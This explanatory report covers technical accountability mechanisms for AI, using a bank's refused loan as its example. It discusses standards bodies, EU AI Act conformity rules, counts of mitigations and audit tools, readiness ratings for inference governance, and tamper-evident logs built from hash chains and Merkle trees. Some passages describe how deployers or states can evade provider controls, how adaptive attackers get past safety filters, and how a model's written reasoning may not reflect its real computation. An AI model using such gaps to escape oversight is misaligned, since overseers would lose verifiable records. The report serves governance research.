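# Technical mechanisms for AI accountability and their role in standards

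## What does accountability for AI require, and what can a technical standard add?

Accountability for artificial intelligence (AI) means making the people and organisations that build or use AI systems answer for what those systems do. The subject draws on law, public administration, computer science and moral philosophy, and has produced many laws, principles and frameworks. Accountability also depends on technical tools, because a regulator or customer who asks how an AI system reached a decision needs a way to check the answer. Technical standards are agreed documents that set out requirements, methods or formats. They can help turn a general legal duty into requirements that a firm can build into its systems and an inspector can test.

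### Accountability as a relation

Accountability has no settled meaning. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review that found 113 different conceptions of it in 217 articles on non-governmental organisations. Much of the work on AI nevertheless starts from a definition in Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about the institutions of the European Union. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a court, a regulator, a professional body, a customer or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and judge that conduct, and the actor may face consequences.

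Bovens counts bad publicity as a consequence, along with formal ones such as fines and disciplinary measures. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office can expose waste and leave parliament to act. But consequences must be possible, because this separates being held to account from merely volunteering information. Kun (2025) applies the same condition to AI in *Can AI be Accountable?* and concludes that there is no accountability without a sanction.

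Accountability in this sense is retrospective. Cranefield and Oren observe that an actor who will have to explain itself later must decide beforehand what information to preserve. If nobody kept the input to a decision, later questioning cannot recover it.

People often use transparency, explainability and liability as substitutes for accountability. Transparency means that information is available. Bovens regards it as only a prerequisite for accountability, since an organisation can publish a great deal without any particular forum examining it. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) ties transparency more closely to the questions people ask, and adds that nobody can infer it from one AI component alone, because access, expertise and control vary with an actor's position relative to the system. Explainability is the extent to which a person can understand why a model produced a given output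 from a given input. Even a perfectly explainable model may have no one who answers for it. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty, but an insurer can settle a claim without anyone having explained what went wrong. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on applications of large language models, found that the literature tends to treat all of these terms as interchangeable.

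Scholars also disagree about whether the AI system itself can be the actor. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, reports that the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders think it can, because people can sanction a system by modifying or deleting it. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, reject this view. They follow the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, and argue that talk of "accountable algorithms" draws attention away from developers, owners and operators. The second view is more useful for standards, because a regulator can fine a firm and a customer can sue it.

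Even when the actor has been identified, the parties have to define the accountability relation. Cooper and colleagues say they must specify who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. Lechterman adds the standard by which the forum will judge, and requires that the actor be able to give the account. He also notes that accountability can verify that someone complied with a norm but cannot supply the norm. A lender may be able to show that it followed its credit policy exactly, but whether the policy is fair remains a question for law and politics.

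### A refused loan

Suppose a bank refuses a loan. The bank scored the application with a model that another firm hosts and updates, and a loan officer confirmed the result. The applicant suspects a mistake, and the financial regulator opens an inquiry. Both want to know which version of the model produced the score, what input it received, under whose authority the bank acted on the score, whether that version had passed its tests, and whether anyone altered the record afterwards.

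European law gives the applicant part of this. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, covers decisions that significantly affect a person and rest on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring. The affected person can obtain from the deployer, here the bank, an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision (activeMind.legal, *Article 86*). *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people need such explanations to challenge errors and discrimination. But the explanation is still the bank's own account. The bank could in good faith base it on a faulty log, or it could describe a version of the model that the supplier has since replaced.

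AI systems often change after release. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that providers change model weights, safety layers and built-in instructions, while deployers change the data and prompts around the model, so the system a regulator inspects may differ from the one that runs a week later. The regulator also needs evidence from at least two firms and one loan officer. In their scheme, the model's provider is accountable through documentation and evaluation reports, the deploying organisation through its role allocation and audit trails, and the professional, here the loan officer, through review records and sign-off.

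Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Legal and administrative forums often deal with it by holding the whole organisation to account, so they don't have to identify the individual responsible. In the loan case, the bank then answers for a model whose inner workings it may never have seen. Cooper and colleagues report that third-party suppliers refuse independent audits on grounds of trade secrecy. The supplier may answer fully to the bank, its paying customer, without owing the applicant anything.

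Good test results can be used to excuse individual errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a tumour detector that is 94% accurate both in evaluation and in use. As long as its mistakes stay within the expected rate, the engineers can cite that accuracy and treat each missed tumour as the system working as designed. A lender could excuse wrongly refusing a loan in the same way. Proof that a model passed its tests is evidence about its overall behaviour, but the applicant is still entitled to ask about one decision.

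The questions call for different families of mechanisms:

- Which model version decided? Proofs about models tie an output to one particular model, and provenance records trace that model to its source.
- On what input? Records made at the moment of the decision preserve what the model received.
- Under whose authority? Signed records link the decision to the person or organisation that approved it.
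- Did that version pass its tests? Audits and behavioural evaluations, which judge a model by its outputs, supply the evidence.
- Did anyone alter the record later? Tamper-evident logs make changes and deletions detectable.

### Proposals, processes and mechanisms

A governance proposal sets out what actors should do about AI, for example that lenders should have a legal duty to log automated decisions. An organisational process is something a firm does, perhaps in response to such a duty. A bank might have a committee that reviews every new model version and signs the minutes. A technical accountability mechanism produces evidence about an AI system that someone else can check. In a simple tamper-evident log, each entry contains a short digital fingerprint of the entry before it. Anyone who edits an old entry has to recompute every later fingerprint to hide the change, and an outsider who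 kept a copy of the latest one will see the mismatch.

The committee and the log cannot replace each other. Even if the minutes were kept honestly, the regulator has only the bank's word that the committee reviewed the version that later went into use. The log can expose an edit, but it cannot show that the committee thought carefully or that the first entry was true when the system wrote it.

A common complaint is that far more documents call for accountability than there are tools to deliver it. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that the technical tools for implementing governance proposals are often lacking. Their example is watermarking, which means placing hidden signals in AI-generated content so that software can recognise it later. Policymakers in several jurisdictions took up the idea while it was still unclear whether the available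 methods would achieve what they wanted. The researchers also acknowledge that many of the tools they catalogue are hypothetical or speculative, so the fact that a tool has a name is little evidence that it works.

A more demanding test is whether a mechanism is implementable, meaning that engineers can build and test it from its specification, at a known cost, and with the access its user will actually have. For example, Chaturvedi and colleagues describe several ways to detect unsupported statements in a language model's output. One analyses the model's internal states, which a bank that rents the model through an online interface cannot see. Another draws several answers to the same question and measures how much they disagree. This method needs no access to internal states, but ten answers take roughly ten times the computation of one, and it misses errors that the model repeats consistently.

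Where a trusted reference text exists, a checker can score how far the text supports an answer. In the reviewers' worked example, the text supports three of four claims, giving a score of 0.75. This is below the deployer's threshold of 0.85, so the answer goes to a human for review. No universal threshold exists, so each deployer has to calibrate one on labelled examples, weighing false alarms against missed errors. Chaturvedi and colleagues treat this choice as an accountability decision that someone must record and justify. A rule that simply requires error detection is therefore hard to test against until someone specifies the data, scoring method and threshold, which are the sort of details that belong in a standard.

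### Standards and the bodies that write them

Standards differ in what they pin down, and a firm can satisfy one kind while leaving the applicant's questions open.

| Kind of standard | What it specifies | What it could settle in the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Management-system | How an organisation runs its processes | Whether the bank assigns roles, reviews risks and keeps documents |
| Test-method | How to measure a property so that different testers get comparable results | How to calculate the model's error rate, and on what data |
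| Product | What a product must do or contain | Which events the scoring system must log |
| Protocol | The format and order of messages between systems | How the supplier signs a log entry so that the regulator's software can check it |

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, belongs in the first row. A certificate under it covers how an organisation manages its AI work but does not establish which model version scored the applicant.

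AI standards are weak on test methods. Chaturvedi and colleagues found no shared metrics for accountability, and the benchmarks they examined measure the quality of outputs but not of oversight or redress. In *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*, a report on the AI Standards Hub Global Summit of 2026, White quotes Luis Aranda, an economist at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), as saying that standards "don't tell you how to measure good". The findings support his complaint as it applies to AI, but it is too sweeping for standards in general, since measurement is the whole purpose of a test-method standard.

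The market can enforce protocol standards, an advantage the other kinds lack. Kun gives the example of network equipment, which manufacturers submit for testing against networking standards because consumers will not buy a WiFi hotspot that works with only some of their devices. He doubts that market pressure is yet strong enough to make AI products accountable. The pressure may be weaker because a log that nobody can verify causes the bank no trouble until there is a dispute, whereas a hotspot that breaks the standard fails on the first day.

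The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work through national members and publish AI standards jointly. Europe's three recognised standards organisations are CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021 to draft AI standards. Experts from industry, academia and civil society apply to join it through their national standards bodies. Agreements with ISO and others allow the European organisations to adopt an international standard in full.

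The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, publishes voluntary guidance such as its AI Risk Management Framework. White reports that American organisations rely on this guidance in the absence of a federal AI law that covers all sectors. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which any individual can join, writes the protocols that computers use to communicate over the internet. Companies also form consortia to write their own specifications. One such consortium, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, develops a format for recording where images and other media came from.

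### How a voluntary standard gains force

Most standards are voluntary at first, and buyers are often the first to make them binding. A public authority can make a standard a condition of a tender. The bank can write one into its hosting contract, so that a supplier that fails to keep logs in the agreed format is in breach. This may be the bank's best way to deal with trade secrecy, since it has much more leverage to bargain for access to evidence before it signs than afterwards.

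Standards can also support accountability in court, where a judge deciding whether a firm took reasonable care can look to a published standard for evidence of what careful firms do. Compliance helps a defendant but does not necessarily decide the case. Cooper and colleagues similarly describe standards of care as a baseline for evaluating deviations, and they warn that such standards do not guarantee accountability on their own.

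The EU has gone furthest in tying standards to law. The European Ombudsman explains that since 1985, EU legislators have limited many product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards. The Commission requests a standard from the European standards organisations, which draft and publish it. The Commission then checks the standard against the law and, if it passes, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's official gazette.

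Citation triggers the presumption of conformity. Under the AI Act's *Article 40*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, authorities must presume that a system that conforms to a cited standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, since public authorities then have to disprove conformity. The supplier of the loan model could choose another technical solution, but it would have to show that the solution meets the requirements.

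Someone still has to establish that the system follows the standard. They do this through conformity assessment, which shows whether a product or organisation meets stated requirements. Depending on the product and the law, either the provider or an independent body carries it out. Standards also apply to the assessors. Under the European Commission's *Article 32* text, an assessment body that meets the relevant harmonised standards is presumed to satisfy the Act's requirements for such bodies.

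The Commission has requested standards on ten topics, including logging, accuracy, human oversight and conformity assessment. It has also asked for a new quality-management standard, because the aims and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match those of the Act. In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, the European Parliament and Council acknowledged that delays to standards and to national arrangements for governance and conformity assessment had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 at the earliest.

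*Article 41* allows the European Commission to adopt its own common specifications if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver a text that neglects fundamental rights, provided that no suitable standard has been cited or is likely to be within a reasonable period. These specifications carry the same presumption of conformity, and a provider that departs from them must justify its alternative as at least equivalent.

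The presumption concerns legal requirements, which may not cover everything a forum needs. For example, the law might require a scoring system to log its decisions, while the cited standard lists the events to record but includes no method of detecting later edits. A supplier that followed the standard would have the presumption for its logging, but a regulator reading the log could not tell whether someone had changed an applicant's entry.

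## Are there more governance proposals than usable mechanisms?

Most counts suggest that there are more governance proposals than usable mechanisms. Published frameworks contain far more recommendations on management, testing and disclosure than on technical controls, and auditors struggle to find tools that give them internal access to the systems they examine. But these counts measure different things. Newer evidence shows that large AI providers already run many of the functions regulators want, often because they need them for billing or to prevent abuse. Evidence that is verifiable from outside the company is much harder to find.

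### What the frameworks recommend

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George et al., 2025) gives the most detailed count of proposals. It breaks down 13 AI risk frameworks from 2023 to 2025 into mitigations, which are individual actions that reduce the likelihood or impact of a risk. The frameworks range from NIST's guidance on generative AI to a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and a California bill. The researchers tried using language models to extract the mitigations, but the models sometimes invented, merged or missed items, so people extracted them instead.

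The final list contained 831 mitigations. Of these, 295 (36%) concerned operational processes, 248 (30%) governance and oversight, 171 (21%) transparency and accountability, and 101 (12%) technical and security controls. The remaining 16, such as "avoiding hype", did not fit any category.

The 12% figure is a poor measure of accountability mechanisms, although it seems to confirm the complaint that technical tools are scarce. It excludes 127 mitigations on testing and auditing, which the researchers classed as operational processes, and 19 on giving third parties access to a system, which they classed as transparency. It also includes many controls that give an outsider nothing to check. Of the 101 technical mitigations, 79 protect the model from theft and tampering, align it with human values or constrain its behaviour. For example, a filter that stops a chatbot from giving advice on weapons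 may work well and still leave no evidence for a regulator. The other 22 deal with content, and include filtering as well as labelling AI-generated material and tracking its origin.

Grouping the mitigations differently changes the share considerably. Testing and auditing, third-party access and content controls account for 168 mitigations, or 20% of the total. Adding the 50 on monitoring after release raises the share to 26%. Both figures are high estimates, because a company can test or monitor a model without showing anyone the results. Even at the higher figure, about three-quarters of the mitigations concern something else.

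The totals also depend on how finely each framework divides its advice. NIST's guidance supplied 203 mitigations and a UK government paper on frontier AI supplied 170, so two documents account for 45% of the count. The California bill supplied only ten, but these are legal duties and could easily matter more than NIST's suggestions. Saeri and colleagues caution that how often a mitigation appears does not necessarily reflect how important it is or how widely it is adopted. They picked widely discussed documents instead of searching systematically, and did not assess what each mitigation costs or whether it works. Most of the advice was for companies that develop or deploy the most capable models. Less of it was for regulators, purchasers and affected people, who would be the main users of accountability evidence.

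In a larger project, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify over 950 laws, regulations, standards and other texts from AGORA, an archive linked to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. By April 2026, the MIT AI Risk Repository's update, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), had brought the number to over 1,000. Only some of these texts are binding law. A separate analysis of the same archive covers 147 AI-related laws that the US Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025.

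The mapping sorts documents by the risks, actors, industries and stages of development they cover. It does not count tools, so it shows that there are many governance documents but not that there are few mechanisms. The classification is also approximate. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that the pilot compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the models tend to mark a topic as covered whenever a document contains governance-related language. It adds that the collection does not represent AI governance worldwide.

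### What auditors have to work with

The fullest survey of tools is an older one, *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), for which Ojewale, Steed and colleagues collected 390 AI auditing tools between August 2022 and September 2023. They started from academic audits, news articles, government reports and existing lists, then searched specifically for the types of tool they had found few of, so a category is less likely to look small only because nobody searched for it. They also interviewed 35 audit practitioners, mostly in North America and the rest in Europe.

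| Purpose of the tool | Number |
|---|---|
| Identifying and managing standards | 184 |
| Analysing performance | 116 |
| Discovering harms | 43 |
| Collecting data | 42 |
| Advocacy after an audit | 13 |
| Transparency infrastructure | 12 |
| Communicating audit results | 2 |

These figures add up to 412, presumably because some tools serve more than one purpose.

The researchers defined a tool broadly enough to include frameworks and other documents. The largest group contains 75 statements of principles and similar texts, along with 41 checklists and other self-assessments. Only 8% of the tools in this group included code or data, while most tools in every other group did. Many of the "tools" are therefore governance proposals themselves, and excluding this group would cut the number of tools by almost half.

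Software for measuring a model's performance was plentiful, with 63 tools for accuracy or safety, 33 for explainability and 27 for fairness, but some practitioners doubted the methods. SHAP, the most popular of these tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output. Ojewale and colleagues cite critics who think its scores are prone to misuse and may not be suitable for helping people contest decisions. If a bank used SHAP to explain why it refused a loan, the applicant would still be relying on the bank's own account.

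The shortage was most obvious in transparency infrastructure, the interfaces and databases through which a model's operator gives auditors controlled access. For-profit companies had built 75% of these tools, and only 25% were open source. Of the tools for collecting data without the operator's help, for-profit companies had built 19%, and 74% were open source. Auditors could therefore either accept access on terms set by the company they were examining, or gather evidence from outside and maintain the software themselves.

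### Evidence that mechanisms are less scarce

Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed 122 accountability studies and classed more of them as work on technical mechanisms (33, or 27%) than as work on regulation or governance (22, or 18%). Another 39 (32%) were conceptual papers or surveys, and 28 (23%) were empirical case studies. If conceptual papers and surveys count as proposals, proposals outnumber studies of technical mechanisms 61 to 33.

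The selection method limits what these shares can show, and technical work could easily be more common than 27% suggests. The reviewers looked for peer-reviewed work on applications of large language models and excluded papers that dealt only with narrow technical performance. They also excluded preprints, which technical researchers often publish first. Only 28 of the 122 studies (23%) scored high on a scale that combined empirical rigour, reproducibility and conceptual contribution, but this figure covers all types of study, so it is not evidence that the technical papers in particular were weak.

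Chaturvedi and colleagues also rated how mature the mechanisms were. They gave high ratings to logging and to retrieval, which supplies a model with relevant documents to base its answer on. They rated human oversight and organisational governance as medium, because researchers had specified them in detail but tested them mostly in simulations. Watermarking was still emerging, as were records that tie each output to a model version, a prompt and its sources. They concluded that mechanisms further from the model are less mature, while the legal duties there are more specific. If so, some of the worst gaps concern whether human reviewers catch mistakes, and better cryptography would do little to close them.

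Researchers tested even the mature techniques under easy conditions. They evaluated retrieval on well-organised document collections, but a bank's files are likely to be messier. They evaluated safety filters against fixed lists of known attacks, although an attacker can adapt to get past a filter.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) provides more direct evidence of supply. It rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI at inference, when a trained model is answering requests, based on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon captured in May 2026.

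| Readiness rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider runs the underlying commercial technology in production | 15 |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs integration or scaling, over roughly 2 to 3 years | 2 |
| Requires research and development | Foundational research exists but key components are missing, for roughly 5 to 10 years | 2 |
| Speculative | Researchers have described the idea, but nobody runs it in production | 1 |

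The 15 deployable mechanisms include usage records for each request, identity checks on account holders, output filters and rate limits. The two near-term ones are logs showing which specialised parts of a model a request activated, and attestation from a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor. Hardware-backed certificates for individual outputs and zero-knowledge proofs that a model computed an output correctly still require research. The one speculative mechanism is energy monitoring for each request.

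A rating of "currently deployable" applies to what Ansari calls the substrate, the technology a governance mechanism could run on. If a regulator demanded usage records for every request, providers could probably comply soon, because they already produce such records for billing. The rating does not cover whether the regulator could trust those records.

### How far to trust the readiness ratings

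Ansari assigned the ratings alone, and then a second rater independently assessed seven randomly chosen mechanisms. The two agreed exactly on five and differed by one step on the others. Cohen's kappa is a common measure of such agreement, and it corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement was five out of seven, or 71%. Ansari reports a plain kappa of 0.53, which implies chance agreement of about 39%. The headline value of 0.74 is a weighted kappa, which penalises disagreements by the square of their distance, so a one-step disagreement on a four-point scale counts only a ninth as much as a three-step one. With seven items, changing one rating would move the weighted value by about 0.13, so it offers only modest support.

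Ansari and the second rater disagreed on two mechanisms: cryptographic signing of an AI agent's actions and inspection of a model's written reasoning. Ansari rated both deployable, while the second rater placed them one step lower. Accepting the second rater's judgements would reduce the deployable total from 15 to 13. Thirteen of the 20 mechanisms had no second rating.

Ansari's selection method may also raise the share of mechanisms rated deployable. Ansari started with 27 candidates and required each to have an academic source and evidence from vendors, which could be a product or a significant absence of one. Ansari then merged some candidates and dropped two that no vendor offered. Including those two would give 15 deployable mechanisms out of 22. The ratings also provide little information about openly released models that people run on their own hardware, where a provider's meters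 and filters don't apply.

The results look much weaker when someone tries to defeat the mechanisms. Ansari tested each one against adversaries in four roles (developer, deployer, user and a person who modifies the model through further training), each at three levels of capability. Against a low-capability user, 13 of the 20 mechanisms were adequate. Against a deployer, the number fell from nine at the lowest level to two at the middle level and none at the highest, that of a state. A state can host a model on its own infrastructure, where a commercial provider's controls don't apply. Ansari coded these results without a second rater.

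Resisting a hostile state is a very demanding test for most regulation. The capability levels come from an earlier taxonomy, whose lowest level covers commercial actors trying to avoid licensing costs or reporting duties. An evasive bank or supplier probably fits best at this level. Of the nine mechanisms that were adequate against such a deployer, seven restrict what a system or its users can do. The other two, tracing requests to accounts and signing an agent's actions, produce records that could help answer the applicant's questions. Signing was also adequate at the middle level, together with attestation from a trusted execution environment. The four providers do not yet offer this attestation through their inference interfaces.

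That earlier taxonomy, from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), covers 20 ways of governing the chips and data centres used for AI. It uses nearly the same scale, defined through the standard technology readiness levels, which run from 1 (a basic concept) to 9 (a proven system). "Currently deployable" means levels 7 to 9. Eight mechanisms reached this tier in some form, including export controls and monitoring of power consumption. Only one of the eight, physical inspection by people, was a verification mechanism.

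Even the deployable hardware mechanisms can be fragile. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but these tests took place in cooperative settings. Ansari found no systematic tests in which the operator disguised the work.

The two taxonomies also rate trusted execution environments differently. In April, Ansari judged that they needed further research before a regulator or treaty body could rely on them to verify AI workloads. The September taxonomy rated their use for inference as near-term. These ratings cover different tasks with different security requirements, so a readiness rating means little unless readers know what purpose and adversary it assumes.

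### Comparing unlike counts

The ratio of 831 mitigations to 390 audit tools has no useful meaning. A mitigation can be a board committee or a specific test, a tool can be a checklist or a program, and each of Ansari's mechanisms covers a whole class of products. The samples also come from different populations. One consists of prominent frameworks, another of publicly listed tools that researchers found mainly through English-language searches, and a third of functions that a few large companies document.

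There also don't need to be as many mechanisms as rules. Banks, shops and government offices are subject to very different laws, but they all use the same protocol, TLS, to encrypt connections to their websites. Similarly, one good format for signed logs could serve a bank's contract with its supplier, a regulator's inspection and a court case. But one legal duty may need several mechanisms. The refused loan, for example, raised five questions, and each needed a different kind of evidence.

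It would be more informative to ask, for each requirement, whether a particular verifier has an implementable way to check it. Ansari began to do this by mapping the inference mechanisms onto four settings. In domestic regulation, seven mechanisms could serve as main levers and nine could support them. The remaining four were irrelevant because no provider offered them. This is a fairly good supply if the companies involved cooperate.

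The mapping also shows how much a mechanism's value depends on institutions, which a count of tools doesn't capture. Attestation, signed records and evaluation reports play only a supporting role in domestic regulation, but they become main tools in an international agreement because the parties can set up a shared authority to check them. Under industry self-regulation, Ansari considered attestation and two other forms of cryptographic verification unworkable because there would be no independent body to do the checking.

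### Why mechanisms lag behind

Principles are easy to write because an organisation needs no access to an AI system to publish them and doesn't have to repair them when a website changes. Non-profits and government agencies produced most of the statements of principles that Ojewale and colleagues found. A journalist they interviewed said that scrapers, programs that collect data from websites, needed constant repair. A government auditor estimated that 90% of the work went into understanding tables and columns of data, but the researchers found no tools designed for this part of an AI audit.

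Governance proposals outnumber usable mechanisms largely because principles are easy to write. Part of this gap is harmless, since every organisation may want its own principles, while auditors can share a browser-automation program. The ease of writing principles is a less convincing explanation for why auditors had many software tools for measuring performance but few for obtaining access.

Limited access to data explains that pattern better. Practitioners told Ojewale and colleagues that Reddit and Twitter had begun charging for the data interfaces that auditors relied on. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers studying its advertising algorithm with data users had donated. The company initially suggested that a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission required this, but backtracked when the agency called that inaccurate. Auditors also feared prosecution under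 the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because collecting data could violate a platform's terms of service.

Better software cannot remove a legal threat or force a company to open an interface. One journalist thought an exemption from the Act would help more than official access, which platforms might arrange to their own advantage. They also argued that inside access can be a trap, and that outputs reveal more about how a system affects people. This may be true for journalism about a public platform, but a loan applicant's case depends on one decision, and outside testing will not produce the record of it.

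The resources needed to build and run a mechanism are mainly an obstacle for the advanced ones. Ansari reports that generating zero-knowledge proofs takes too much computation for them to be used with the largest models. For chips that count their own computations, most of the effort would go into development. One design would add security circuits that take up less than 1% of a leading AI chip, although Ansari suspects that protection against physical attacks would need more space. The hardware taxonomy cites an estimate that development would take between 18 months and four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the chips to be in use. These obstacles cannot explain why a provider that already logs every request doesn't give regulators a verifiable copy.

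Another explanation is that the people who write rules and the people who build systems seldom work together. Ansari observes that policy researchers and lawyers invoke "on-chip metering" or "hardware kill switches" without examining whether anyone can build them, while engineers who study hardware security rarely consider governance. Practitioners interviewed by Ojewale and colleagues described a similar gap between compliance staff and engineers. One auditor worried that lawmakers were adopting the language of audits before settling the basic question, "What are we auditing for?" This separation probably helps explain why requirements are vague. But the evidence for it comes from interviews and researchers' impressions, and none of these studies compares the results of mixed and separate teams.

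Weak demand is the most convincing explanation for why there is so little evidence that outsiders can check. The mechanisms that providers already run mostly help them charge customers, prevent abuse and allocate computing capacity. Google and Amazon sell protected computing environments as general infrastructure, but neither offers attested inference through its main AI interface. Ansari attributes this to product decisions, and considers changing them the cheapest single step towards better verification. The loan case suggests why a provider might hesitate. The applicant would benefit from proof of which model produced the score, but the bank would have to pay for it and might prefer not to invite questions.

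The evidence for weak demand is still indirect. Ansari worked from product documentation, which shows what vendors offer but not why. Integrating attestation with a large commercial service may be harder than it looks from outside. A major public buyer could test the weak-demand explanation by requiring attested inference in its contracts, since providers would then have to supply it or explain what prevents them.

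### Where the shortage lies

Ideas for mechanisms are plentiful. The main shortage is assurance, followed by adoption. Reuel and colleagues, who helped define technical AI governance as a research field, use the term for technical analysis and tools that support AI governance. They organise its open problems around six capacities: assessment, access, verification, security, putting rules into practice, and monitoring the wider AI ecosystem. They apply these to data, computing power, models and deployment. Another list of possible mechanisms would add little because so many problems and candidate solutions are already on record.

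Working tools also exist, but they cover some tasks better than others. Companies can choose from many tools for measuring accuracy, logging requests or filtering outputs. When Ojewale and colleagues finished collecting tools in 2023, there were far fewer for outsiders who wanted to find out where organisations used AI, obtain evidence from them or press for changes after an audit.

The lack of assurance becomes clear from the verification mechanisms that Ansari rated as deployable. There are four, and each falls short of what an independent verifier would need:

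- Providers sign records of an agent's actions so that they can authenticate the records themselves, but they have not deployed a form that third parties can verify.
- Reports on a model's capabilities describe tests without independent or cryptographic proof of the results.
- Logs can link an answer to its sources, but they are not tamper-evident.
- A model's written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced its answer.

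Ansari concludes that commercial components are common, but that few mechanisms are both auditable by outsiders and hard for adversaries to defeat. This conclusion fits the evidence better than a general claim that technical tools are missing. In the loan case, the supplier may keep a log and the bank may have an accuracy report, but a regulator would struggle to confirm that the log was complete or that the report described the version in use.

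Adoption is a separate problem, because practitioners can use the same tools in incompatible ways. In a survey of 152 audit practitioners by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, cited by Ojewale and colleagues, 62% used existing tools, but only 7% followed a standardised framework for the whole audit. Two auditors could therefore run the same fairness software on the same loan model and reach different conclusions because they chose different data, metrics or thresholds. A test-method standard could specify those choices without requiring a new tool.

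## How can records of what an AI system did be made trustworthy?

Outsiders can rarely tell whether an AI provider's request log is complete and unedited. Cryptography can expose later changes and deletions with little overhead. False entries and unrecorded events are harder to deal with, and the remedies mostly depend on evidence from other parties.

### What a useful record holds

A record of an automated decision should let an investigator reconstruct the decision and judge whether it was appropriate. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, argues that many logs are good enough only for reconstruction. With the stored input and the same model, an engineer can reproduce a score, but may still be unable to tell whether the right data was available or whether a reviewer should have overridden the result. A fuller record of the refused loan would look like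 this:

| Part of the record | Content in the loan case |
|---|---|
| Model version | The version number and a digital fingerprint of the model file |
| Input | The applicant's income, debts and credit history as the model received them |
| Output | The score, the threshold and the rule that turned the score into a refusal |
| Tool calls | Requests to outside services, such as a credit bureau, and their replies |
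| Human approval | What the loan officer saw and decided |
| Identity and authority | Which system acted, for which firm, and within what limits |
| Time | A timestamp and a sequence number |

The threshold for human review matters as much as the model's score. In Solozobov's example, a payment with a fraud score of 0.72 goes through because human review starts at 0.75. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, investigators have to find out whether the model scored it wrongly or the threshold was unsuitable for that type of payment. The model and the business rules often have separate logs, with different formats and retention periods.

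Solozobov also rated how many of six kinds of evidence different systems produce without extra instrumentation. Rule-based systems produce five, systems that combine rules with machine learning produce three, and machine-learning models with human oversight produce one. Systems in which several AI agents delegate tasks produce none. These ratings are one author's judgements, not measurements. The ratings for agents may be too pessimistic, since they are based partly on delegation chains lacking clear limits on authority, which engineers can add.

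An ordinary log is weak evidence when the party under scrutiny keeps it. An administrator with the right permissions can edit an entry, backdate it or regenerate the whole file. Access controls and backups protect the log from outsiders and junior staff, but the firm controls these protections too. This is also a problem for honest firms, which cannot prove that they have not altered their logs. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents. It accepts that an agent's own records are useful for monitoring, but not that such records alone can settle a dispute with a third party.

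### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Tamper-evident logs use a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint called a hash. One common function, SHA-256, always produces a 32-byte hash. Changing a single character produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

In a hash chain, the system hashes each new entry and then hashes the result together with the previous link:

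link n = H(link n−1 ‖ H(entry n))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two values end to end. Editing any entry changes every later link. But a computer can rebuild a million links in seconds, so the chain offers little protection unless an outsider has kept a copy of the latest link.

Hash chains are also an inefficient way to prove that a log contains a particular entry. To check the first of 1,048,576 entries against the latest link, a verifier needs the hashes of all 1,048,575 later entries, or about 33.6 megabytes.

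A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes this proof much shorter. For a log with eight entries, A to H, the system builds the tree as follows:

1. It hashes each entry, which gives eight values.
2. It joins neighbouring values and hashes each pair, which gives AB, CD, EF and GH.
3. It does the same again, which gives ABCD and EFGH.
4. It hashes those two together to get a single value, the root.

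To prove that entry C is in the log, the operator supplies the hashes D, AB and EFGH. The verifier hashes C, combines the result with D to get CD, combines AB with CD to get ABCD, and combines ABCD with EFGH. If the final hash matches the root, C is in the log at that position. The verifier learns nothing about the other seven entries beyond the three hashes supplied.

The same method works for the larger log. Since 1,048,576 is 2 multiplied by itself 20 times, 20 rounds of pairing reduce all the entries to one root. The proof needs one hash from each round:

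20 hashes × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

The verifier hashes the disputed entry and then computes 20 more hashes. The entry's position, written as a 20-digit binary number, determines whether each supplied hash goes on the left or the right. Doubling the log to more than two million entries adds only one hash, or 32 bytes, to the proof.

### Signed tree heads and outside witnesses

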